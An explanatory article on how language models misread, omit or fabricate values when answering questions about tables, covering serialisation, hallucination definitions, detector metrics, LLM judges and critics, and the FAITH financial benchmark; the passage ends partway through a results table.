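# Hallucinated and fabricated answers when language models read tables: how they arise and how they are detected

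## How language models answer questions about tables, and how an answer can be wrong

Table question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language from one or more tables, such as balance sheets, patient records or a statistics office's spreadsheets. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, have become the usual tool for it because people can use them without knowing a query language. Their answers are fluent even when the table doesn't support them. An answer may contain a figure that appears nowhere in the table, or one that belongs to another row.

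*Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 277 papers, divides questions about tables into retrieval questions and reasoning questions. A system can answer a retrieval question by finding the right cells, while a reasoning question also requires inference from them. Both kinds can be asked about this small table.

| Revenue, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
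|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 138 |
| South | 80 | 76 |
| East | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 250 | 279 |

"What was revenue in the South in 2025?" is a retrieval question. A harder question is which region grew fastest, and by how much. To answer it, the system must read six cells, exclude the Total row, and divide each region's change in revenue by its 2024 figure. North grew by 18/120, or 15%, South shrank by 5%, and East grew by 15/50, or 30%, so the answer is East, by 30%.

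### Two routes to an answer

In one approach, the model receives the table as text, together with the question, and works out the answer in words. It usually writes intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. In the other approach, the model writes a short program in Python or the database language SQL, and a computer runs it on the table. For the revenue question, the program would subtract one column from the other, divide by the 2024 column, and return the region with the largest result. The division is then exact. In one common set-up with this approach, the model sees only the column names and a few sample values.

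*Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) compared the routes on two versions of the same tables. One version had clean columns, and the other replaced some of them with a single column of free text, so East's row might read "revenue rose from 50 to 65". On the clean tables, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 45.4% of the questions correctly by reading, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.1%, while two systems that write SQL reached 69.1% and 69.6%. On the free-text versions, the SQL systems fell to 38.7% and 24.1%, while GPT-4o lost only 3.4 points. Weaver, a hybrid that hands some steps to SQL and others to a language model, scored highest on the free-text versions, at 57.7%.

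These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better on both versions. But the SQL systems' drop in performance has a cause outside the model. A simple query can compare numbers in a column but not numbers inside sentences, so a stronger model helps only to the extent that it can write code to extract them.

### What serialisation loses

For the reading route, somebody has to write the table out as a line of text, in a format such as CSV, Markdown, HTML or JSON. This step is serialisation. In CSV the revenue table becomes:

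```
Region,2024,2025
North,120,138
South,80,76
East,50,65
Total,250,279
```

The model receives this as one string, with the line breaks as characters like any others. The string keeps every value but loses the grid layout. On paper, 65 sits beside East and under 2025, so a reader can see both facts at once. In the string, 65 is the third field of its line, and 2025 doesn't appear near it. To connect the two, a model has to match the value's position in its line to a header's position three lines earlier. *RoTA* (2026), which proposes feeding tables to models in another form, gives the example of a bare "26", which could be an age, a score, a rank or a year. Only delimiters, headers and the order of the fields tell these apart. *Table-GPT* (2023) had already pointed out that models learn mostly from text that runs in one direction, while a table also needs reading from top to bottom.

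Models partly rebuild the table's grid. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of a model's internal activity, found some features that track the row number in Markdown tables and others that track the column number. Zhou and colleagues report that models locate a cell by counting delimiters. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that, across 16 models, the early layers encode the table broadly, the middle layers pick out the cells that matter to the question, and the late layers form the answer.

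Counting is probably more reliable on five short lines than on a line of sixty fields. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*. They gave three small models (two Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5 Mini) artificial tables of 256 cells. In each question, they named a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row. They wrote out every table both row by row and column by column, and in the column version each header was next to its values.

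On tall tables, with 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row-by-row text than with column-by-column text. On wide tables, with 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points lower. The wrong answers from one of the Qwen models suggest why. When it read a wide table row by row, 69% of its wrong answers came from the right row and 4% from the right column. When it read a tall table column by column, 77% came from the right column and 7% from the right row. In both cases, the model usually found the right group of cells in the text but chose the wrong position within that group.

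That test was narrow and used small models, and another result suggests the opposite. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which one column, among up to 60 others, contained the answer, and a model had to find and copy it. Accuracy stayed at or near the ceiling at most table widths. The tasks differ, though. In the copying test, the planted column matched the answer in every training row, which is a strong hint, whereas Ma and colleagues' models had only column names to go on. So a model can still reconstruct columns after serialisation, but whether it succeeds depends on the model, the table's shape and the format. Zhou and colleagues found that no single format works best across models and datasets.

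### Five wrong answers

Here are five ways for a model to go wrong on the revenue question.

- It skips the East row and answers "North, 15%". Everything this answer says about North's own growth is true. The fault lies in the row that is missing from the comparison.
- It finds East and the 30%, and adds that East's revenue reached "$65". The table's heading says "$ million", so the amount is too small by a factor of a million.
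- It answers "East, 23.1%". It has read both of East's cells correctly and taken the right difference, 15, but has divided by the 2025 figure, 65, when it should have used 50.
- It answers "East, 30%" and mentions that East's profit rose to $9 million. The table contains no profits at all.
- It writes in its steps that North's 2025 revenue was 128, works out North's growth as 6.7%, and concludes "East, 30%".

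The last answer is correct, and anyone who grades final answers alone will pass it. The misreading is harmless here only because North was not going to win either way. Ask for total growth instead and it would matter. In this table the Total row happens to give it away, since 128, 76 and 65 add up to 269 and the table says 279. (Whether written steps agree with the table is a separate matter from whether they reflect what actually led the model to its answer.)

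*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data referencing error" for several of these mistakes. It covers cases where the model cites a table value wrongly or leaves out a value that the question requires. The skipped East row and the misread 138 both qualify. The invented profit does too, because the paper's definition of a wrong citation includes made-up table content. The 23.1% fits less easily, because the model cited both cells correctly and then divided by the wrong one.

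### Which of these are hallucinations?

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed more than once. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any statement that the source document did not support, even if the statement was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, people also used the term for false statements about the world.

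A hallucination, in the broad sense now common, is output that reads as plausible but is false or unsupported by the supplied data. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the table or text that the model received, as 128 for North does. An extrinsic hallucination comes from the model's own knowledge and conflicts with established facts. An example would be explaining East's growth by a merger that never took place. Fabrication is the kind of hallucination in which a model states a figure, row or source that exists nowhere in the data, like the $9 million profit. The correct answer, 30%, is also absent from the table, but it is not a fabrication because it follows from two cells that are there.

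Authors define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. In the older usage, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a 2023 survey by Ji and others, an extrinsic statement cannot be confirmed from the source but may be true. The invented profit would be extrinsic in this sense. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined both terms for language models. It calls content extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, and it counts content that the input merely fails to support as inconsistent with the input. The profit looks intrinsic under this definition, but *HalluLens* also classes statements that the input neither supports nor refutes as extrinsic, so the profit is arguably either.

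They also distinguish hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, they consider the answer outdated but not hallucinated. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, a benchmark built on financial tables, cite the same taxonomy but describe extrinsic hallucination as a failure to match established facts about the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Two rates of "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore not be comparable.

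Some wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as a special case of error, the plausible falsehood, and state that not all errors are hallucinations. Suppose a model answers the revenue question with "North, which added $18 million". North did add $18 million, more than any other region, but the model has taken "fastest" to mean "by the most dollars". It would be odd to call this a hallucination, because the model reported the figures correctly and only misread the question.

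### Is an arithmetic slip a hallucination?

The 23.1% is harder to place, and researchers disagree about it.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues hide numbers in the text of large American companies' annual reports and have models restore them from the tables. Some of the numbers are in a cell, and others must be calculated, such as a change from one year to the next or a ratio of two items. They count a wrong result as an intrinsic hallucination in either case. A decent argument for this is that the table determines East's growth rate just as firmly as its revenue, so a text that gives the rate as 23.1% contradicts the table and misleads an investor who relies on it.

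Kalai and colleagues similarly class a miscount as an intrinsic hallucination in one of their examples. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. *HalluGuard* (2026) goes further and divides hallucinations into data-driven ones (factual errors) and reasoning-driven ones (logical missteps). It classifies 1,946 of 1,985 wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as reasoning-driven. If nearly every wrong answer in mathematics is a hallucination, the word seems to add little to "error".

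Liu and colleagues, by contrast, want to reserve "hallucination" for a false picture of the world. If a model has the right picture but chooses a poor plan, they call that a planning error. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *The ORCA Benchmark*, which tests chatbots on 500 everyday calculation problems. Several of them work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the reference answers. They label an arithmetic slip "calculation error" and keep "hallucination" for invented data, constants or references. Calculation mistakes made up 33% of the errors they found in five chatbots available in October 2025, and rounding problems another 35%. Counting those two groups as hallucinations would give a much higher hallucination rate for the same answers.

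Under the formal definition from Liu and colleagues, whether an arithmetic slip counts as a hallucination depends on what the reference world includes. They define this world as a set of possible states, a history of the interaction, and rules about what is admissible. A truth function marks each claim in an answer as true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false. If the rules include arithmetic, the miscalculated claim "East grew by 23.1%" is false and therefore a hallucination by the letter of the definition, regardless of how Liu and colleagues discuss planning errors in the surrounding text. If the reference world is only the eight numbers and their labels, the claim is arguably unknown, because the table contains no growth rates.

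A table of revenues doesn't include profits, so the invented claim that East made a $9 million profit is also unknown. It falls outside the definition unless the rules declare the table complete or the answer implies, as it usually does, that the figure came from the table. The dispute is therefore about whether the reference world contains only the cells or also everything that follows from them. Liu and colleagues would probably accept this, since their main demand is that benchmark builders say which world they mean.

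The errors are also hard to sort in practice. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles in which connected points must have different colours. Connections that the models had invented explained a significant fraction of every model's wrong answers, and the vast majority for some models, even though these answers looked like failures of logic. Likewise, a wrong percentage can come from a mistake in the division or from correctly dividing a number that was never in the table, and the final answer alone often does not show which.

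Separate names are more useful to anyone checking answers because the errors need different checks. Comparing a cited value with its cell will catch the 128, but catching the 23.1% requires redoing the calculation.

### Benchmarks and the scores of a detector

Three sets of questions recur in the experiments. Pasupat and Liang (2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. It contains 22,033 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia tables to require operations such as comparisons, superlatives and arithmetic, according to *TAPAS* (2020). TableBench tests core skills on tables, including numerical reasoning. FinQA contains finance questions that require reasoning over both tables and the surrounding text. Because WikiTableQuestions is old, Zhou and colleagues suspect that it was in models' training data, which would inflate their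 scores on it.

Accuracy on such a collection is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A detector, which tries to pick out the wrong answers, needs other measures. Suppose a detector scores ten answers by how suspect each looks, and four of them are wrong. Ranked from most to least suspect, the answers are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, right. The detector flags the top five.

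Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. F1 combines the two into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but a detector can get a moderate F1 without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. A detector that flagged all ten answers would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a critic, a model used only to find data referencing errors, that reached an average F1 of 78.2%.

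All three measures depend on the threshold above which the detector flags an answer as wrong, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

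When wrong answers become rarer, AUROC also stays the same, other things being equal, but precision falls. If the same detector checks 100 answers of which only 4 are wrong, it still flags 3 of the 4 wrong answers and a third of the right ones, now 32 of 96. Its precision drops from 60% to about 9%, so someone checking the 35 flagged answers will find only 3 errors.

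## Table values that are misread, invented or left out

Yang and colleagues recognise two kinds of data referencing error. In an incorrect citation, like the misread 138 in the revenue example, the model gets a single item wrong by stating a wrong value, taking a value from the wrong row or column, or making up table content. Omitted information, like the skipped East row, occurs when the question calls for every row, or every row that meets some condition, and the model leaves at least one out.

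In one example of an incorrect citation, a model reading a table of acting awards gave an entry from the "Organization" column instead of the award, "Best Supporting Actress". In an example of an omission, a model listed a table row by row and left out only the row for October 23. Both models interpreted the layout correctly but slipped when reproducing the entries.

An incorrectly cited value is usually easier to catch than an omitted one, because it appears in the text and a checker can look it up.

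### Counting the errors

Yang and colleagues report three measures:

- the error rate, which is the share of all responses that contain at least one data referencing error
- the share of wrong answers whose response contains such an error
- the share of responses with an error that still reach the correct answer.

On WikiTableQuestions, about 140 of 1,000 answers (14.0%) from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (numbers set during training), contained a table-value error. About 66 of these answers (46.9%) were still correct, and about 75 were wrong. Table-value errors appeared in 32.6% of the model's 229 wrong answers and 8.5% of its 771 correct ones.

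These counts don't show how many of the 75 answers are wrong because of the slip. A response can misquote one cell and then fail for an unrelated reason, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading the ratio as causal. Eliminating every slip would raise accuracy by at most 7.5 percentage points, from 77.1% to 84.6%, if all 75 answers became correct.

### How far to trust the judge

Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, as a judge to find the errors. Some of the models they tested were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and often reconsider with the word "Wait". The researchers split each response at those points and gave the judge one segment at a time. For every table value quoted in a segment, the judge checked whether the table contained it and whether the tested model had matched it to the right row and column. Where the model tried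 to list all rows, or all rows of some type, the judge compared the list with the table. The researchers told the judge to ignore mistakes in arithmetic or logic.

The judge is also given the correct answer to the question, which can help it catch a misreading. In one Olympic medal table, the Soviet Union's gold medals appeared as "\*7\*", and a model misread the 7 as silver medals and concluded that the Soviet Union had won the most silver. Without the correct answer, Sonnet 3.7 accepted this as a reasonable reading of an odd notation. When given the answer, it identified that the 7 was in the Gold column and found that the Soviet Union had three silvers to Sweden's four.

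Three PhD-level annotators reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and found 92.67% of them correct on average. That is good, but the sample came from a set with equal numbers of flagged and clean segments. When only one response in twenty contains an error, a few false alarms per hundred would raise the measured error rate a lot. The judge probably also misses some errors. Comparing a response with the correct answer reveals a problem only if the final answers differ, so the judge may well miss misquotations in responses that end correctly. If so, the true number of correct answers with an error is higher than 66 in 1,000.

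Omissions are a bigger worry because LLM judges are worse at detecting them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted flaw. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the other, where 0.5 is chance. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that models struggle to identify what is missing from a document even when they are given the original.

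A judge of table answers also has the table and can check the answer against it row by row. A similar method helped in the clinical test, where detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of the two methods that Fox and colleagues built this way caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The 92.67% for Sonnet 3.7 covers both kinds of error, so we can't tell from it how many omitted rows the judge missed. Because the judge may have missed some, the error rates below are more likely to be too low than too high.

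### Results across models, formats and tasks

The models have 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. (Llama 4 Scout fits that range only by the 17 billion it uses at any one time, out of 109 billion.) These are the results on WikiTableQuestions with tables in JSON, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Wrong answers with an error | Responses with an error that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
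| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 14.0 | 32.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 16.2 | 35.5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3 | 17.6 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1 | 19.3 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8 | 35.5 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8 | 38.0 | 60.5 | 36.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5 | 46.0 | 66.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7 | 46.5 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

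Larger models make fewer errors within the Qwen3 family, but size does not reliably predict the error rate across families. Distill-Qwen-7B has more than three times the error rate of Qwen3-8B.

Accuracy is not a reliable guide to data-referencing errors either. Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further training on table questions with a reward for correct answers. The training raised accuracy by 33 points, but the error rate also rose slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that data referencing is a separate skill. They may be right, but they count a response as faulty if it contains even one error, however many values it cites. A model that writes out more of the table has more chances to make an error, so the trained model could be citing each value more reliably and still have a higher error rate. Measuring errors per cited value would show whether its citations became more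 reliable.

Qwen3-8B's error rate varied somewhat with the table's format (14.0% with JSON, 14.3% with Markdown and 17.5% with CSV), but it varied more with the task. On the finance questions of FinQA, 33.6% of its responses contained errors, and 56.9% of those responses still gave the correct answer. On SciTab, where a model decides whether a claim about a table from a scientific paper is true, the error rate was 14.1%, and 65.6% of the responses with errors gave the correct answer. SciTab has only two possible answers, so a misquoted number often doesn't change the answer. In one response, Qwen3-8B copied 0.714 as 0.704 but still correctly found that 0.763 was larger. On ToTTo, where the task is to describe part of a table in words, the error rate was 18.5%.

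One of the published TableBench figures for Qwen3-8B is probably a mistake. Of the model's 493 responses, 52 (10.55%) contained an error. The model got 111 questions wrong, and 34 of those responses (30.63%) contained an error. The other 18 responses with an error were therefore correct, which is 34.6% of the 52, but the published figure is 13.43%. All the other rows that report the three measures are consistent, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy.

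### Why a second look rarely helps

Reasoning models often miss slips of this kind even when they recheck their work. Yang and colleagues show Qwen3-8B counting first places in a table of 20 cycling results. The model listed the placings row by row but skipped the sixteenth row, a first place, so it counted 16 first places instead of 17. It then wrote "Wait", renumbered the rows from zero and recounted, but it left out the same row and reached 16 every time.

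Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying more on its own text than on the table after a first mistake. This seems plausible, because by the second count the model had already written a list of placings just above, and copying from that list is probably easier than going back to a table of eight columns. Since the list was wrong, recounting from it would repeat the error.

Research on mathematics problems supports this. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer. Four of them, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and the two Distill models, are also in the table above. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Many of the unchanged answers were already right, so the 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is. The effect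 on accuracy is a fairer measure. The later passages made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Pointing out an error doesn't always lead a model to correct it either. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts that signalled a mistake into models' reasoning. In solutions after the first, the models mostly refused to correct themselves or changed the wording but kept the faulty logic.

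Instructing the model in advance did little to reduce these errors. Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to use only the table, not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything, and to make sure that every cited value matched. The error rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 14.0% to 12.5%, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points. The instruction gave the model no new way to check a cell, and the error may occur before the model could start checking.

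Some evidence for that comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text as it produces the next word. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* analysed 200 lookup questions and found that the middle layers had failed to focus on the right cell in 52.8% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 74.4% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. In the remaining wrong answers, the model had focused on the right cell, so attention is only part of the cause. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues raised a model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value and saw fewer errors afterwards, but they did not test this at scale.

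How accurately a model reads a cell also depends on the cell's position. In *NeedleInATable*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a cell's row and column numbers and asked for its contents, using tables from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32. Models, even GPT-4o, did better on the first and last rows than on the middle ones, and their accuracy fell as the tables grew.

### Filtering and resampling

If models can't reliably catch their own errors, another model might. Yang and colleagues used such a model, called a critic, in two ways. Both depend on a model picking its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a careful response one time and a careless one the next.

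In filtering, the model answers each question eight times. The critic counts the data referencing errors in each response, and filtering keeps only the responses with the fewest errors. A majority vote among these responses can then decide the final answer. The critic does not pick a single response because one that cites every cell correctly can still get the arithmetic wrong.

Resampling happens within a response. The model writes until the next "Wait", and the critic checks that segment. If the critic finds an error, the model discards the segment and tries again, up to eight tries, before moving on. This keeps the errors that the critic catches out of the text that the model can later copy from. Models that don't divide their responses with "Wait", such as Llama 4 Scout, have to regenerate the whole response.

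The first critic was Sonnet 3.7 with the correct answer supplied. Nobody would have that answer in real use, so the results estimate what a very good critic could achieve. The estimate may be too high, because a critic that knows the answer can become stricter with responses that are heading for a different one. Resampling would then select for correct answers as well as accurate citations. Yang and colleagues say that the critic assessed citations separately from final answers, and they quote a verdict in which it attributed a wrong final answer to calculation.

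They also report results on both the full benchmark and a subset of questions for which at least one of the eight responses contained an error and at least one did not. Gains are larger on the subset because it excludes questions where a critic has nothing to choose between. For Qwen3-8B on WikiTableQuestions, filtering raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 70.4% on the subset of 1,509 questions, but from 77.6% to 79.7% on all 4,344. On the subset, a majority vote without any critic reached 70.8%, about as good as filtering, and a majority vote after filtering reached 73.5%.

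### A critic that doesn't know the answer

Yang and colleagues trained a small critic from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for practical use. They cut Qwen3-8B's responses to the WikiTableQuestions training questions into segments, which Sonnet 3.7 labelled. They first trained the critic to imitate Sonnet on 2,000 segments, and it produced malformed output when they skipped this stage. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,712 more segments. The critic wrote its own analysis of each segment and received a reward if its verdict matched the label.

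They tested the critic on 3,600 segments from three models and three benchmarks, half of them with an error. Its overall F1 was 78.2%, against 69.5% for the same model without the training. Flagging every segment in an evenly split set gives an F1 of 66.7%, so the untrained model was barely better than no detector. The trained critic is clearly better, but still not reliable as an alarm. If its precision and recall were both 78% on the balanced set, it would wrongly flag 22% of clean segments. Then, if only one segment in ten contained an error, fewer than three in ten of its flags would be right. A false alarm does little more than trigger another draw in resampling, but it would be a nuisance in a tool that warns readers.

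Another version of the critic learned from artificial errors, which the researchers made by swapping values between rows or columns, deleting a row the response had used, or removing one item from a list in the response. This method takes fewer resources, but the critic did worse than the untrained model in some less familiar settings, such as FinQA and Llama 4 Scout's responses.

The table shows accuracy gains from resampling, in percentage points. "Judge" is Sonnet 3.7 given the correct answer, and "critic" is the trained 4B model without it.

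| Model and benchmark | Full set, judge | Full set, critic | Subset, judge | Subset, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTableQuestions | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 12.0 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, FinQA | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
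| Llama 4 Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 6.2 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, TableBench | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, FinQA | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 12.0% is the full-set result for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, and it depends on the judge that has access to the correct answer. With the trained critic, the same model gained 6.9 points. The full-set gain averages about 3.9 points across the nine rows with the judge and 2.5 with the critic. Some of the small gains mean very little. For example, Qwen3-8B's 1.0 point on TableBench amounts to five questions.

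On WikiTableQuestions, Qwen3-8B gained 1.8 points with the judge, about a quarter of the 7.5 points it would have gained if every wrong answer containing a slip had been corrected. For Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama 4 Scout, the share was about a fifth. So most of the wrong answers containing a slip stayed wrong, either because the new draft slipped again or because the model failed at a later step.

The critic also made these errors less common, which matters to anyone who reads the working as well as the answer. Qwen3-8B's error rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 14.0% to 10.1%, and Distill-Qwen-7B's from 46.0% to 30.6%. Yang and colleagues take the success of simple resampling as a sign that these errors are largely avoidable and don't reflect a lack of ability. That fits the examples of the medal table and the cycling results, which any of these models could presumably read correctly in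 some attempts. But nearly a third of Distill-Qwen-7B's responses still contained an error after up to eight tries per segment.

### Larger models in 2026

It is unclear how often the larger models of 2026 misquote tables, because most tests report accuracy, which doesn't separate misread cells from other mistakes. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on synthetic spreadsheets in the style of private equity funds, given as comma-separated text. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 with reasoning 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking 80.2%.

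Average accuracy fell from 86.2% on the easiest file to 48.6% on the largest, which listed 152 companies. The average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not process 6 of the 24 files, so the drop is probably smaller for the newest models. Many of the questions ask for a count, total or average over a whole fund, and skipping a single row can make any of these wrong. The drop is consistent with models omitting more rows from longer tables, but harder arithmetic could also cause it.

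In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) also found that rows were hard to retrieve from images of tables. GPT-5.2 returned the right column about 95% of the time when asked for it by number, but the right row at most 5.1% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the numbering, which started at zero and left out the header, so a model that counted differently would be off by one throughout. GPT-5.2 did better on these structural tests when it received the table as text.

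*WildTableBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring data referencing errors, again with images. Its error analysis separates errors in locating the right part of a table and in reading a cell from errors in reasoning and comprehension. Locating and reading errors were the main problems, and locating errors rose especially sharply in the weaker models.

Models that can run code on the original files don't have to copy each value themselves, but they can still commit to a mistake early. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports August 2026 results for models that used code to work on 80 tasks with real spreadsheets and documents. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 54% of the tasks on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and defended it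 to the end, much as Qwen3-8B did with its 19 rows.

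## Errors of scale and calculation in company reports

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on several benchmarks, and it misquoted tables most often on FinQA, whose questions come from company reports. Companies usually give amounts in thousands or millions and say so only once, in a heading, and many of the figures that analysts want have to be calculated. A model can therefore read every cell correctly and still be wrong by a factor of a million, or do the right calculation with the wrong items.

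Zhang and colleagues built FAITH, the benchmark of hidden figures, to measure errors of this kind.

### How FAITH hides a figure

Large American companies file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In one section, managers discuss the year's results in tables and prose. Zhang and colleagues took this section from 10-Ks that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024, drew ten sentences at random from each, and replaced one number at a time with a blank. The model has to restore the number and its unit, given the tables, the sentence that introduces each table, and the sentences just before and after the incomplete one. A typical item has 19 tables and nearly 13,000 characters of material.

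Nobody has to write questions or answers for this test, because the company has already published the right figure. A bank could build the same test from its own confidential documents. But a blank is only usable if it meets three conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** Only one answer can be correct. "Revenue in the East rose by ___" could take 30% or $15 million, so the prompt includes a hint about whether a percentage or an amount is wanted.
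- **Consistency.** The hidden figure has to agree with the tables. If a sentence gives operating income as $500 thousand and the table gives $500 million, a model that reads the table correctly will lose the point. Zhang and colleagues rely here on the care that companies take over their 10-Ks.
- **Answerability.** The material has to contain what the model needs. If the blank is a growth rate, both years' figures must be there.

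Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each blank could be answered, and kept only the blanks that all three models classified as answerable. This left 2,406 blanks from 453 companies, which they call the main split. For a smaller pilot split of 300 blanks from nine companies, financial experts decided what was answerable.

The blanks fall into four types by the reasoning they require:

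- A direct lookup needs one cell.
- A comparative calculation uses one measure in different periods or categories, as with the East's growth rate.
- A bivariate calculation combines two measures, such as profit and revenue in a profit margin.
- A multivariate calculation needs three or more measures, or a chain of steps.

Experts classified the blanks in the pilot split by type of reasoning. For the main split, each tested model classified the reasoning it had used, and each blank got the most common label among the models that answered it correctly. The four types add up to 2,386 blanks, 20 short of the total. Those 20 probably have no label because no model filled them in correctly, in which case the results by type leave out the hardest blanks.

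Scoring allows for rounding and for different ways of writing a number. "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" both become 1,230,000,000. The last nonzero digit sets a number's precision, and the scorer rounds both numbers to the coarser precision before comparing them. For example, an answer of $20.24 million matches a hidden value of $20.2 million. The scorer checks units such as dollars or per cent separately, while words like "million" count as part of the number.

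This rule can accept large errors when the answer is a round number. The last non-zero digit of $20 million is in the tens of millions place, so a hidden value of $24.9 million rounds to $20 million, and an answer about a fifth too low would pass.

### Accuracy by model and type

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the main-split results for 11 of them, as percentages except in the last column. "Number" is the share of answers with the right number, regardless of unit. The other headings give the count of blanks.

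| Model | Overall | Number | Lookup (1,606) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.7 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 7 of 10 |
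| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.3 | 81.8 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 4 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 1 of 10 |
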